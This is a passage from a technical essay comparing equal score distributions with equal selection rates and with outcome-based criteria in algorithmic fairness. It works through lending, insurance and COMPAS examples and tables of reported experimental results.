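| Total variation | 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.55, 0.8 | 0.001 |

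Under Wasserstein-1, every gap shrinks by 0.1, so the smallest gap closes completely. Under Wasserstein-2, every gap halves. A limit on the largest gap doesn't change the top pair, because their gap is already within the limit. The total variation rule changes only four scores, each by 0.05. Four people in each group then have an exact counterpart in the other, but the 0.9 in A and the 0.1 in B do not change. Generali Lince and colleagues see this as a difference in philosophy, since a Wasserstein penalty spreads a compromise over everyone, while total variation gives full parity to some people and none to the rest. Total variation leaves out the people who are far from any counterpart, because matching them requires the largest score changes.

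### Ties and small groups

The optimality proofs assume that no two people in a group have the same score. The 200 loan applicants have only four distinct scores, so the formula has to split ties, giving different new scores to people who had the same one. In group B, for example, 15 of the 45 people with 0.6 should move up to 0.75, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 30. Across both groups, 125 of the 200 applicants are in ties that the formula has to split.

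Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001, to every score. Two applicants with identical records can then get different scores by chance, and only one may get a loan. Treating tied people alike avoids this but severely restricts the scores. A rule that does so and keeps the order can give these applicants exact parity only if it uses at most two scores, one for the lower half of each group and one for the upper half.

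Small groups cause a different problem, because the lender has to estimate each group's distribution from a sample. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the expected largest gap in selection rates after their adjustment is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the sample size for the smaller group. This bound holds for any original model, but it is 0.60 for a sample of 100 people, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 14,400 people.

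They report far smaller gaps in their experiments, and at least one looks too small. The largest gap between male and female students after adjustment was 0.02 in data on 649 Portuguese students, with about 195 in the test sample. Two random samples of that size from the same distribution would typically differ by more than 0.1. The small gap would make sense if the adjustment had used the test students' own scores to estimate the distributions, but then we could infer little from it about future students.

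Wang and colleagues kept the samples separate in their California study. The groups were white, Black and Asian adults, and full adjustment reduced the largest distance between any two groups by 71%, from 0.279 to 0.082. The Black and Asian groups were the furthest apart at every tolerance, so an auditor who compared each group only with white adults would have missed the largest gap.

### Changing the training

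Agarwal and colleagues enforce parity during training with a method called a reduction, which turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones. They round scores to a grid so that only finitely many thresholds matter. The algorithm sets a penalty for each violation at each threshold, trains a model with these penalties, raises the penalty wherever a gap remains, and repeats. The final predictor picks at random among the models from different rounds. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* criticizes the rounding for introducing error and adding another setting to tune.

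Chzhen and colleagues compared the reduction with their own adjustment, using random forests for both. Each cell gives the squared error, then the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold.

| Prediction | No constraint | Reduction | Averaging by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| Grades of law students | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
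| Grades in a US youth survey | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| Grades of Portuguese students | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| Grades at an unnamed university | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

The reduction raised the squared error by between 7% and 45%, and averaging raised it by between 14% and 65%. But averaging left smaller gaps on all five datasets, so neither method is clearly better.

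The result for law students is odd because averaging added 0.018 to the error even though the initial gap was only 0.11. By the formula for added error, the scores of white and non-white students at the same position would have to differ by a root mean square of 0.27 or more, which is hard to reconcile with selection rates that never differ by more than 11 percentage points. Part of the increase probably comes from errors in the original model or from the way Chzhen and colleagues chose its settings. They shortlisted settings with an error within 10% of the best and then picked the one with the smallest gap.

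Jiang and colleagues add a penalty to logistic regression instead. Training minimizes

α × prediction loss + (1 − α)β × (sum of the groups' Wasserstein-1 distances to the barycenter),

where α and β set how much parity counts. At each step, the algorithm sorts the scores, matches each person with a counterpart in the barycenter, and pulls the two scores together. They also tested a version that never sees the group as an input, and an adjustment after training that matches 100 quantile bins to the barycenter. Each cell below gives the error rate at a threshold of 0.5, followed by the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds, added up over all pairs of groups.

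| Data | Groups | No constraint | Penalty | Penalty, group not an input | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 4 | 14.2%, 0.806 | 19.9%, 0.044 | 23.0%, 0.023 | 17.4%, 0.042 |
| German credit | 2 | 24.8%, 0.103 | 30.6%, 0.003 | 30.6%, 0.010 | 25.8%, 0.023 |
| Bank deposits | 5 | 9.4%, 0.610 | 11.4%, 0.050 | 11.4%, 0.018 | 10.0%, 0.062 |
| Crime in communities | 8 | 11.6%, 7.649 | 31.3%, 0.039 | 31.3%, 0.051 | 32.1%, 0.680 |

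The penalty nearly removed the gaps, but the error rates suggest that it also removed much of the information in the scores. About 30% of the German borrowers were bad risks, 11% of the bank's clients took out a deposit, and by definition about 30% of the communities had high crime. A model that always predicted the more common label would have had almost the same error rates as the penalized models. Scores below 0.5 might still rank people usefully, but Jiang and colleagues don't report ranking accuracy.

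The reported error is averaged over 100 thresholds, so it can be low even when the score is uninformative. For example, giving every bank client a score of 0 would be wrong about 11% of the time at every threshold, while the unconstrained model's average error was 13.8%. On the income, credit and bank data, adjusting the scores after training looks like the better choice, since it removed most of the gap with a smaller rise in errors at a threshold of 0.5.

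Jiang and colleagues also tried adding a constant to each group's scores, chosen to equalize selection rates at 0.5. This raised the total gap over all thresholds from 0.806 to 1.058 on the income data and from 0.610 to 1.057 on the bank data.

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026), in *OT-FairBoost*, apply a similar penalty to gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They penalize the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. For a person in a group of n people, the slope of the penalty is

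(2/n) × (own score − counterpart's score in the other group).

Each new tree therefore pulls a person's score toward their counterpart's in proportion to the gap between the two. Under Jiang and colleagues' penalty, the pull is the same whatever the size of the gap. Tied scores are common because a tree gives everyone in the same branch the same prediction. Raising one tied person's score slightly would match them with a different counterpart than lowering it would, so the penalty has one slope for a small increase and another for a small decrease. Shilova and colleagues use the slope for an increase and show that the two converge in large samples.

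On income data for 34,003 people in Tennessee, the penalty reduced the difference in selection rates between men and women from 18.5 to 1.4 percentage points. The chance that a random high earner outscored a random low earner fell only from 88.5% to 87.5%. Averaging by position removed the difference and lowered that chance to 86.8%. Predictions worsened much more on the crime data, where the average absolute error rose by 48% with the penalty and by 56% with averaging. The largest gap in selection rates at any threshold fell from 0.67 to 0.10 with the penalty and to 0.06 with averaging. A third method reduced the Wasserstein-2 distance by about 95%, but the largest gap rose to 0.76, so a small Wasserstein distance alone is weak evidence of similar decisions.

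Training can also go wrong because the penalty is computed from samples. Le (2026), in *Convergence of empirical subgradients for optimal transport-based objectives*, proves that for smooth models and distances such as Wasserstein-2, the points where training can settle approach those of the true problem as the sample grows. The proof doesn't cover Wasserstein-1, whose gradient changes direction abruptly when two scores meet. In toy examples that combined such a distance with a non-smooth model, Le found a false minimum even in large samples.

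### Predicting without the group

When a rule or policy forbids using group membership in individual decisions, guessing each person's group from their other characteristics and applying that group's adjustment generally does not work.

Suppose a lender knows only which of two equally large districts an applicant lives in. In the North, 80% of people belong to group A and everyone scores 0.7. In the South, 80% belong to group B and everyone scores 0.3. If the lender corrects the scores as if everyone in the North belonged to A and everyone in the South to B, 20% of A and 5% of B end up scoring 0.7. Some of the gap remains because a fifth of the people in each district get the other group's correction. Generali Lince and colleagues give another example of this failure.

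Exact parity here requires the two districts to have the same distribution of scores, and the most accurate way to achieve that is to give everyone 0.5. This raises the squared error by 0.04, compared with 0.024 if the lender knew each person's group. The increase is larger when the lender doesn't know the group because it can't raise or lower the scores of only some people in a district.

Divol and Gaucher worked out the best group-blind score in general, and Generali Lince and colleagues extended the result to partial adjustment. For each person, the solution uses the original score h and a measure of how typical their characteristics are of one group:

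d = P(A given characteristics)/π_A − P(B given characteristics)/π_B.

It pairs people with positive and negative values of d and gives both members of a pair the same score,

(|d₂|h₁ + |d₁|h₂) / (|d₁| + |d₂|).

Scores change the most for people whose characteristics strongly indicate one group, and people with d = 0 keep their scores. In the example, d is 1.2 in the North and −1.2 in the South, so both districts get 0.5.

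This can reverse the order of two people in the same group. Suppose there is also a central district where half the people belong to each group and everyone scores 0.65. Their d is 0, so they keep 0.65, while people in the North drop from 0.7 to 0.5. A member of A in the North now ranks below a member of A in the center who is less likely to repay. Adjustment by known group never reverses the order within a group. The group-blind score also still uses information about groups, which it gets from the district. A lender with an imperfect record of group membership, such as a guess from surnames, can include it as another characteristic. As the record becomes more accurate, the solution approaches the one for known groups.

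The methods of Jiang and colleagues and of Shilova and colleagues can use the group only during training, so that they don't need it at prediction time. On the census income data, Jiang and colleagues' group-blind model had an error rate of 23.0%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone. In Tennessee, Shilova and colleagues' model ranked people slightly better than averaging by known group did. But its task was easier, because it left a small gap between men and women, and the comparison measured that gap only in the final decisions.

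## Equal score distributions compared with equal selection rates

A lender whose scores satisfy score parity also satisfies label parity at any threshold it applies to everyone. Score parity, the stricter condition, is worth imposing if it prevents harm that label parity allows, or if it has no added downside. Both can be true, but this depends largely on whether the lender knows each applicant's group.

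### What equal selection rates allow

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender with 200 applicants approves 50 people in each group, so label parity holds. Suppose it also offers a lower interest rate to anyone scoring above 0.8. Twenty people in A get the lower rate, but only five in B. Label parity at 0.5 allows this because it concerns only who gets a loan. The lender could impose label parity at 0.8 too, but it would need another constraint for every tier it added later, while score parity covers every tier.

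A model can also satisfy label parity by moving a few people just past the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the lender selects 20% of A and 5% of B. If a new model raises fifteen people in B from 0.6 to 0.81 and changes no other scores, both rates are 20%. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two groups' scores is still 0.15, and raising the threshold to 0.85 brings back the old rates.

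Equal selection rates can be fragile even if nobody has tampered with the scores. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) notes that small errors in a score can change decisions near the threshold, which makes it harder to calculate valid confidence intervals for the gap in selection rates. With a threshold of 0.59, the lender approves half of each group. If the model scored everyone 0.02 too low, the lender would reject the people at 0.6, and the approval rates would fall to 20% and 5%. The same error would leave the Wasserstein-1 distance unchanged, and errors of up to 0.02 in either direction could change it by at most 0.04.

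### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to get label parity is to leave the scores alone and use a different threshold for each group. In the example of averaging by position, the five people in A have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the five in B have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 for A and 0.45 for B approves two people in each group. The score distributions still differ as much as before, and the lender turns down someone in A with a score of 0.6 while approving someone in B with 0.5.

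Setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to satisfy label parity. Once the lender has fixed a common selection rate, it can't do better than approve the highest scorers in each group. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) shows that the best classifier has this form even when the rule allows a small gap in selection rates, with a lottery for people exactly at a threshold. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) also sets a threshold for each group and writes all the thresholds as functions of a single number.

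Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, report a finding by Cruz and Hardt that changing the training data or the training process never gives a better trade-off than using a separate threshold for each group on a model that is already as good as possible. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, this held for most such models.

Separate thresholds require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019) point out in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification* that disparate-treatment laws forbid the explicit use of group membership in some applications. But score parity by averaging positions also requires knowing each applicant's group, so such a law is not a reason to prefer it to separate thresholds.

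### Why the best decisions are the same

Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen (2023), in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, proved that score parity and label parity lead to the same decisions when the lender knows the groups and wants as few errors as possible. The most accurate classifier under label parity approves exactly the people whose score is at least 1/2 after averaging by position. Chzhen and colleagues had already shown that this averaged score is the most accurate one under score parity.

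The idea behind the theorem is short. Approving a person who will repay with probability s is correct with probability s, and refusing them is correct with probability 1 − s, so approval adds 2s − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Under label parity, the lender approves the same share r of each group, and it should choose the top r. Compared with refusing everyone, the expected gain per applicant is

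∫ from 1 − r to 1 of [2 Σ_a π_a Q_a(p) − 1] dp,

where Q_a is the quantile function of repayment probabilities in group a and π_a is the group's share of applicants. As r grows, the lender moves down one position at a time in every group at once. Each step helps as long as the average probability at that position, Σ_a π_a Q_a(p), is above 1/2. That average is the score-parity score, so the lender should stop where it reaches 1/2.

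For the ten people, the averaged scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85 in both groups. A cut at 1/2 approves the top two in each group, as the separate thresholds did. (The middle pair averages exactly 0.5, so approving or refusing both makes no difference.) If the original scores are true probabilities, the lender expects 6.8 correct decisions out of ten, compared with 7.0 without any constraint. The same theorem gives this cost exactly:

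lost accuracy = E|η − 1/2| − E|f* − 1/2|,

where η is the original probability and f* the averaged one. Here this is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02. Gaucher and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound, the square root of the squared error that score parity adds, but for these people it is 0.105, about five times the true cost.

The result also holds for lenders with other costs. Divol and Gaucher state it for any ratio between the two kinds of error, with the cut at the break-even threshold instead of 1/2. Gaucher and colleagues extend it to measures such as the F1-score, which rewards a classifier for finding the people who will repay without approving many who won't. The best cut θ then solves

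(base rate) × θ = average of max(f* − θ, 0).

For the ten people, θ is about 0.36, so the lender would approve four in each group. The lender can therefore use the same averaged score for all of these goals and change only the cutoff.

Under the theorem, a lender that has already accepted label parity loses no further accuracy in its decisions by adopting score parity. If its decisions do get worse, the cause must be ties, poor estimates or a badly chosen threshold. The theorem assumes true probabilities and no ties, but real lenders have only estimated probabilities, and some of their applicants have tied scores.

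Gaucher and colleagues conclude more broadly that label parity and score parity are equivalent "at the optimum". They say a classifier has strong demographic parity if its labels can be produced by cutting some score with equal distributions across groups at 1/2. But every classifier with label parity meets that definition, because its labels, 0 or 1, can serve as the score. The useful part of the result is that a single score, much more informative than the label, works for all cost ratios.

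It also gives a lender with one threshold little reason to adjust its scores. Separate thresholds lead to the same approvals and keep the original probabilities, which the lender may need for other purposes.

### When the lender doesn't know the group

When a model can't use group membership, requiring equal score distributions can reduce accuracy more than requiring equal selection rates. Suppose a lender knows only which of four districts an applicant lives in, and everyone in a district has the same probability of repayment.

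| District | People in A | People in B | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 180 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.05 |

Each group has 300 people. With a break-even threshold of 0.4, the lender's most profitable policy with equal selection rates is to approve districts 1 and 2, which contain 200 people from each group. With a threshold of 0.6, the most profitable such policy is to approve districts 1 and 3, which contain 100 from each. District 2 offers no profit at 0.6, so the lender balances district 1 with the smaller and safer district 3.

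People in district 3 are refused at a threshold of 0.4 and approved at 0.6. No single score can produce both decisions, because anyone who passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one. If the gain on a good loan and the loss on a default add up to $1,000, the best policy earns $110,000 at 0.4 and $40,000 at 0.6. A score that puts districts 1 and 2 together at the top also earns $110,000 at 0.4, but only $30,000 at 0.6.

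Divol and Gaucher prove that, when there are two groups, cutting the best score-parity score is optimal at every threshold if the best label-parity classifier never approves anyone at a higher threshold whom it refuses at a lower one. If it ever does, cutting the score is suboptimal at one or more thresholds.

### What happens in training

In 2023, Han and colleagues tested whether penalizing the difference between the groups' average scores during training produces equal score distributions or equal selection rates. They trained a four-layer neural network in three ways: without a constraint, with a penalty on the mean difference, and with adversarial training. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts each person's group from the score, and trains the first network to make those predictions less accurate. They repeated each test on ten random splits of the data. The task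 was to predict high income from US census records, except in one dataset, where it was to predict employment. All figures are percentages, and ABCC is the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds.

| Data and groups | Training | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in mean scores | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | No constraint | 85.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| | Mean penalty | 85.3 | 14.2 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
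| | Adversarial | 80.0 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Adult, gender | No constraint | 85.5 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| | Mean penalty | 85.0 | 15.6 | 1.3 | 12.9 |
| | Adversarial | 76.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ACS income, gender | No constraint | 81.8 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| | Mean penalty | 80.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| | Adversarial | 78.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| ACS employment, gender | No constraint | 81.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
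| | Mean penalty | 81.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| | Adversarial | 77.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On the Adult dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute, the penalty reduced the mean gap by 96%, but ABCC by only 46% and the gap in selection rates by only 26%. Before the penalty, the mean gap and ABCC were both 20.0, which happens when one group has the higher selection rate at every threshold. Afterwards they were 0.8 and 10.8, so each group must have had the higher selection rate at some thresholds. The mean gap shrank mostly because these opposite gaps cancelled out.

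On the employment data, label parity can mislead someone choosing a model. The penalized and adversarial models have almost the same gap in selection rates, and the penalized one is four points more accurate. But its ABCC is more than three times as high, so it would be the worse choice if the threshold might change. The mean penalty doesn't always fail, though. On the ACS income data, it removed about 80% of every gap for gender.

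Adversarial training had the lowest ABCC in all seven of Han and colleagues' comparisons. For gender on Adult, however, its accuracy was 76.3%, close to the 75% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. The scores still ranked people fairly well, with an average precision of 69%, compared with about 25% for random scores. Probably very few people scored above 0.5, which would make the selection rates equal without helping anyone.

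ABPC, which is twice the total variation distance, also fell only from 98.6% to 87.9% on average and varied widely between runs. A tiny ABCC with a large ABPC suggests the model had compressed the scores into a narrow range where the groups still differed. An employer that hired from the top of such a ranking could select from the groups at very unequal rates.

Han and colleagues conclude that researchers have underestimated the tension between fairness and accuracy. Their experiments show that a low mean gap can make a model look fairer than it is. But the experiments don't compare the smallest loss of accuracy needed for score parity with the smallest loss needed for label parity. By the theorem, these losses are equal for decisions with known groups.

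Some of these gaps differed in size in later comparisons. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments, preparing the data the same way for every method. On Adult with race, the unconstrained model had a selection-rate gap of 12.2 points and an ABCC of 12.6, about a third lower than before, for the same 45,222 people. On a smaller extract of the employment data, the gender gap was only 0.6 points, and they advise against using that dataset to test fairness. The contrast between the two employment models is therefore less reliable evidence about real disparities, though it still shows how the measures can disagree.

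HSIC, a penalty that measures general dependence between the prediction and the group rather than only a difference in means, gave the best trade-off. Adversarial training was the only method whose trade-off the developers couldn't easily control. The benchmark also found that the gap at one threshold can be larger than the average gap across thresholds, which ABCC measures. In the COMPAS reoffending data, selection rates differed by 13.4 points between genders, while ABCC was 5.8.

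Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, found a similar partial effect with simpler models. On the Adult dataset, they penalized differences between the groups' mean scores, expressed as log-odds instead of probabilities. At the strongest penalty, the gap in selection rates between men and women fell by 41%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. They warn that lowering the penalty term doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, so they measure that gap separately.

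A benchmark that evaluates scores may still not test whether score distributions are equal across groups. Defrance and colleagues compare ten methods on both yes-or-no decisions and scores, but their formula for demographic parity in scores uses each group's mean. The measured disparity would be zero for a model whose groups have different score distributions but the same mean.

### The case for score parity

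Jiang and colleagues wanted parity to hold when the threshold changes, and Han and colleagues give two examples of such changes. A college has different numbers of places and applicants each year, and a doctor may use a different threshold for patients with a family history of a disease. The college example is a good one, but the doctor example isn't, because the patients face different thresholds and a family history may be more common in one group.

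When a law or contract fixes the passing score, the threshold rarely changes, so label parity at that score is enough for the pass-or-fail decision. A capacity limit instead fixes the number of people selected, so the threshold changes with the applicant pool.

A college that knows everyone's group and may use it doesn't need adjusted scores, even if its threshold moves. It can admit the top 20% of each group one year and the top 25% the next. If it does this for every possible rate, it is selecting people by their rank within their group, and those ranks have the same distribution in every group. Separate thresholds that move every year therefore amount to score parity.

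The argument is stronger when many users choose thresholds and don't know which group each person belongs to. For example, a credit bureau could adjust its scores once and sell them to lenders with different costs. By the theorem, each lender that applied its own break-even threshold to the scores would make the most profitable decisions compatible with equal selection rates.

But the bureau can equalize the distributions only among the people in its own records. If the high scorers in A mostly borrow from large banks, a small lender may see lower scores among its applicants from A than among those from B. A lender with its own repayment records could also re-estimate the original probabilities and undo the adjustment.

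Scores sometimes affect people without any threshold being applied. Defrance and colleagues point out that a human decision-maker may consult the score, especially when the decision has a high impact on someone's life. A website may also rank people by score, and an insurer may use it to set prices. Label parity at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't usefully limit the differences between groups in any of these uses. Under score parity, members of each group are equally likely to hold any given place in a ranking, and the distribution of prices is the same for each group.

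Full parity constrains scores nobody uses, but if the lender knows the groups, then by the theorem this doesn't make its decisions any worse than label parity would. The constraint is a more serious problem if the model can't use the group, as in the example of the four districts, or if somebody needs accurate probabilities in the unused region. Partial score parity is a reasonable compromise in those cases.

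### Lowering one group's scores

Neither condition specifies whether to raise the lower selection rate or reduce the higher one. Both therefore allow levelling down, which means reaching equality by making one group worse off without making anyone better off.

In an illustration by Gaucher and colleagues, the most accurate unconstrained classifier selects 70% of one group and 24% of the other. Under label parity, the classifier uses separate thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 and selects 47% of each group, which is 23 percentage points lower for the first group and 23 higher for the second.

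For the 200 loan applicants, the outcome depends on the lender's costs. Averaging the scores by position gives the top five applicants in each group a score of 0.9 and the next fifteen a score of 0.75.

| Gain on a good loan, loss on a default | Break-even threshold | Loans to A and B, original scores | Loans to A and B, averaged scores | Expected profit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300, $700 | 0.70 | 20 and 5 | 20 and 20 | $5,000 and $3,500 |
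| $100, $600 | 0.86 | 20 and 5 | 5 and 5 | $750 and $300 |

With the lower threshold, fifteen people in B gain a loan and nobody in A loses one. With the higher threshold, fifteen people in A lose their loans and nobody in B gains one. Averaging raised the scores of fifteen people in B from 0.6 to 0.75, which is still too low if they need 0.86.

The same thing happens under label parity, where the most profitable policy also approves five people in each group. The lender could add a rule that no group's selection rate may fall, but it would then have to approve 20 people in each group, and its expected profit of $750 would become an expected loss of $1,950. Unless somebody covers that loss, the lender may stop lending. Anyone imposing either kind of parity should therefore check how many approvals each group gains or loses, as well as the gap between groups.

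### A lender with one threshold and an insurer that sets prices

Suppose the lender earns $300 on a good loan, loses $700 on a default, and uses its scores only to approve people and forecast defaults. It is allowed to use group membership and has decided to equalize selection rates.

| | One threshold, original scores | Label parity, original scores | Score parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
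| Loans to B | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected profit | $5,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Defaults forecast in A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.25 |
| Defaults forecast in B | 0.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

Both kinds of parity lead to the same number of loans and the same profit, and both need the same lottery among the people in B who score 0.6. If the original scores are accurate, the label-parity forecasts are right for each group, while the score-parity forecasts are right only in total. The lender should choose label parity and keep its original scores.

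Now suppose an insurer uses the ten people's scores as their probabilities of making a $1,000 claim, and charges each person their expected claims.

| Position in own group | Expected claims in A | Expected claims in B | Premium under score parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Second | $500 | $300 | $400 |
| Third | $600 | $400 | $500 |
| Fourth | $800 | $500 | $650 |
| Highest | $900 | $800 | $850 |

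The insurer could satisfy label parity by marking the top two people in each group as "high risk", without changing anyone's premium. The average premium would still be $620 in A and $420 in B. Taking $100 off every premium in A and adding $100 to every premium in B would equalize the averages, but the highest premium would then be $800 in A and $900 in B. To give both groups the same range of prices, the insurer needs score parity.

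Score parity in prices makes some customers pay more. Two people with expected claims of $500 would pay $400 if they belonged to A and $650 if they belonged to B. The premiums still total $5,200, enough to cover all expected claims if everyone stays. If a competitor offered the people in B their original premiums and they all left, the insurer would collect $2,600 from A and expect to pay out $3,100. Score parity is therefore much easier to sustain if every insurer in the market has to follow it.

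## Equal score distributions compared with criteria that use true outcomes

A lender can check both score parity and label parity without knowing who repaid. Both can therefore hold even if the score is informative in one group and random in the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider this a serious flaw in label parity, and note that this difference between groups can arise by accident when a lender has little data on one group.

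### Error rates, separation and calibration

Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds, which requires equal selection rates across groups among people with the same true outcome. If 80% of the applicants in one group who would repay get loans, 80% of those in the other group must get them too. The rates must also match among applicants who would default. The groups therefore have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among applicants who would repay.

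Separation extends this idea to scores. It requires equal score distributions among people with the same outcome, so for every threshold t and each outcome y,

P(S > t | Y = y, G = a) = P(S > t | Y = y, G = b).

Separation gives equal error rates at every threshold, just as score parity gives equal selection rates at every threshold.

Calibration within groups requires each score to match the share of positive outcomes among the people in each group who receive it. For example, 70% of those who score 0.7 must have the positive outcome. Sufficiency is slightly weaker, because the share at each score must be the same in every group but needn't equal the score. A lender that converts calibrated probabilities into points from 300 to 850 loses calibration but keeps sufficiency.

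| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Does a perfect score meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score parity | Scores among all members | Only if base rates are equal |
| Separation | Scores among people with the same outcome | Yes |
| Sufficiency | Outcomes among people with the same score | Yes |

The best-known dispute between these criteria concerns COMPAS, a risk score used by US courts. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. As Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*, the two findings are compatible, because ProPublica measured error rates and Northpointe measured calibration.

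### Why calibrated scores have unequal averages

If a score is calibrated in a group, its average in that group equals the group's base rate. To prove this, divide the group by score. Among the people who score s, a share s has the positive outcome, so

base rate = Σ P(S = s | G = g) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = Σ P(S = s | G = g) × s = mean score,

where the sums run over all scores s. (For continuous scores, an integral replaces the sum.) Score parity implies equal mean scores, so a calibrated score can have it only if base rates are equal. The same proof works for sufficiency. Let f(s) be the share of people scoring s who have the positive outcome. The average of f(S) in each group is then its base rate, and score parity would make these averages equal.

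If the base rates are 40% and 20%, the groups' mean calibrated scores must differ by 0.20. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at least as large as the difference in means, so at some threshold the selection rates differ by at least 20 percentage points. A perfect score has a 20-point gap at every threshold. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate is also calibrated, but a threshold of 0.3 would select everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Better predictions can therefore reduce the largest gap, but not below 20 points.

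Equal base rates do not guarantee score parity. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its exact chance of landing heads.

| Room | Coins | People whose coin lands heads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 labeled 0.75, and 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 of 20 |
| B | 10 labeled 0.6, and 10 labeled 0.4 | 10 of 20 |

If each person's score is the number on their coin, the scores are calibrated and average 0.5 in both rooms. But a threshold of 0.7 selects 60% of room A and nobody in room B.

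Calibration can also be lost when scores are turned into decisions. With a threshold of 0.5, 75% of the people predicted to get heads get them in room A, compared with 60% in room B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that applying one threshold to calibrated scores usually produces such a gap, whereas parity and separation still hold at any threshold. It constructs separate decision rules for each group, with some decisions made at random, to make the success rates equal.

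Separation conflicts with score parity as well. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates at some threshold, then

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups. If the groups' base rates are 40% and 20%, their selection rates are 50% and 40%. With different base rates, the selection rates can be equal only if the true and false positive rates are equal, in which case the decisions are no better than random selection.

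Separation and sufficiency can't both hold either, unless base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. Under separation, f(S) has the same average m₁ in both groups among people with the positive outcome, and the same average m₀ among everyone else. A group with base rate p therefore has an overall average of p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, which sufficiency requires to equal p. Subtracting this equation for one group from the other gives

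p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B)(m₁ − m₀).

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1. Since f is a share between 0 and 1, f(S) must then be 1 for everyone with the positive outcome and 0 for everyone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the best-known version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). For calibrated scores, they needed only equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome, rather than full separation.

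### Who bears the error

Suppose the positive outcome is bad, such as a default or a disease, with a base rate of 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Each group has 100 people, half at higher risk and half at lower risk. Averaging the two groups' scores at each rank gives both groups a mean score of 0.30.

| People | Actual risk | Score after matching | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half of A | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
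| Lower-risk half of A | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Higher-risk half of B | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Lower-risk half of B | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 |

On average, the matched scores understate the risk in A by 10 percentage points and overstate it in B by 10. A different common mean between 20% and 40% would split the error differently, but the two errors would still add up to 20 points. If the groups differed in size, the smaller one would have the larger error, because averaging by position changes its scores more.

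A lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 0.4 would now turn down the higher-risk half of B, although their actual risk is only 0.3. If its limit were 0.5, it would approve the higher-risk half of A, and 30 of those 50 people would default. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) describes an argument from earlier research that such loans can harm the group they are supposed to help. Borrowers who default may go into debt and find it harder to get credit later.

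Garg and colleagues add that groups can have different score distributions simply because the lender knows less about one of them. In their example, the lender predicts repayment perfectly in group A but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.5, and half of B would repay. The scores are calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.7, the lender approves every creditworthy applicant in A and nobody in B. Lowering the threshold doesn't help the lender choose among applicants in B, because they all have the same score.

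One proposed alternative to adjusting the scores is to collect more information. If a new calibrated score keeps all the information in the old one and adds more, then at any fixed selection rate it approves at least as many people who would repay and no more people who would default. Collecting more information is a good first step for a lender with poor data on one group, but it can't remove the conflict between calibration and score parity if the groups' true base rates differ.

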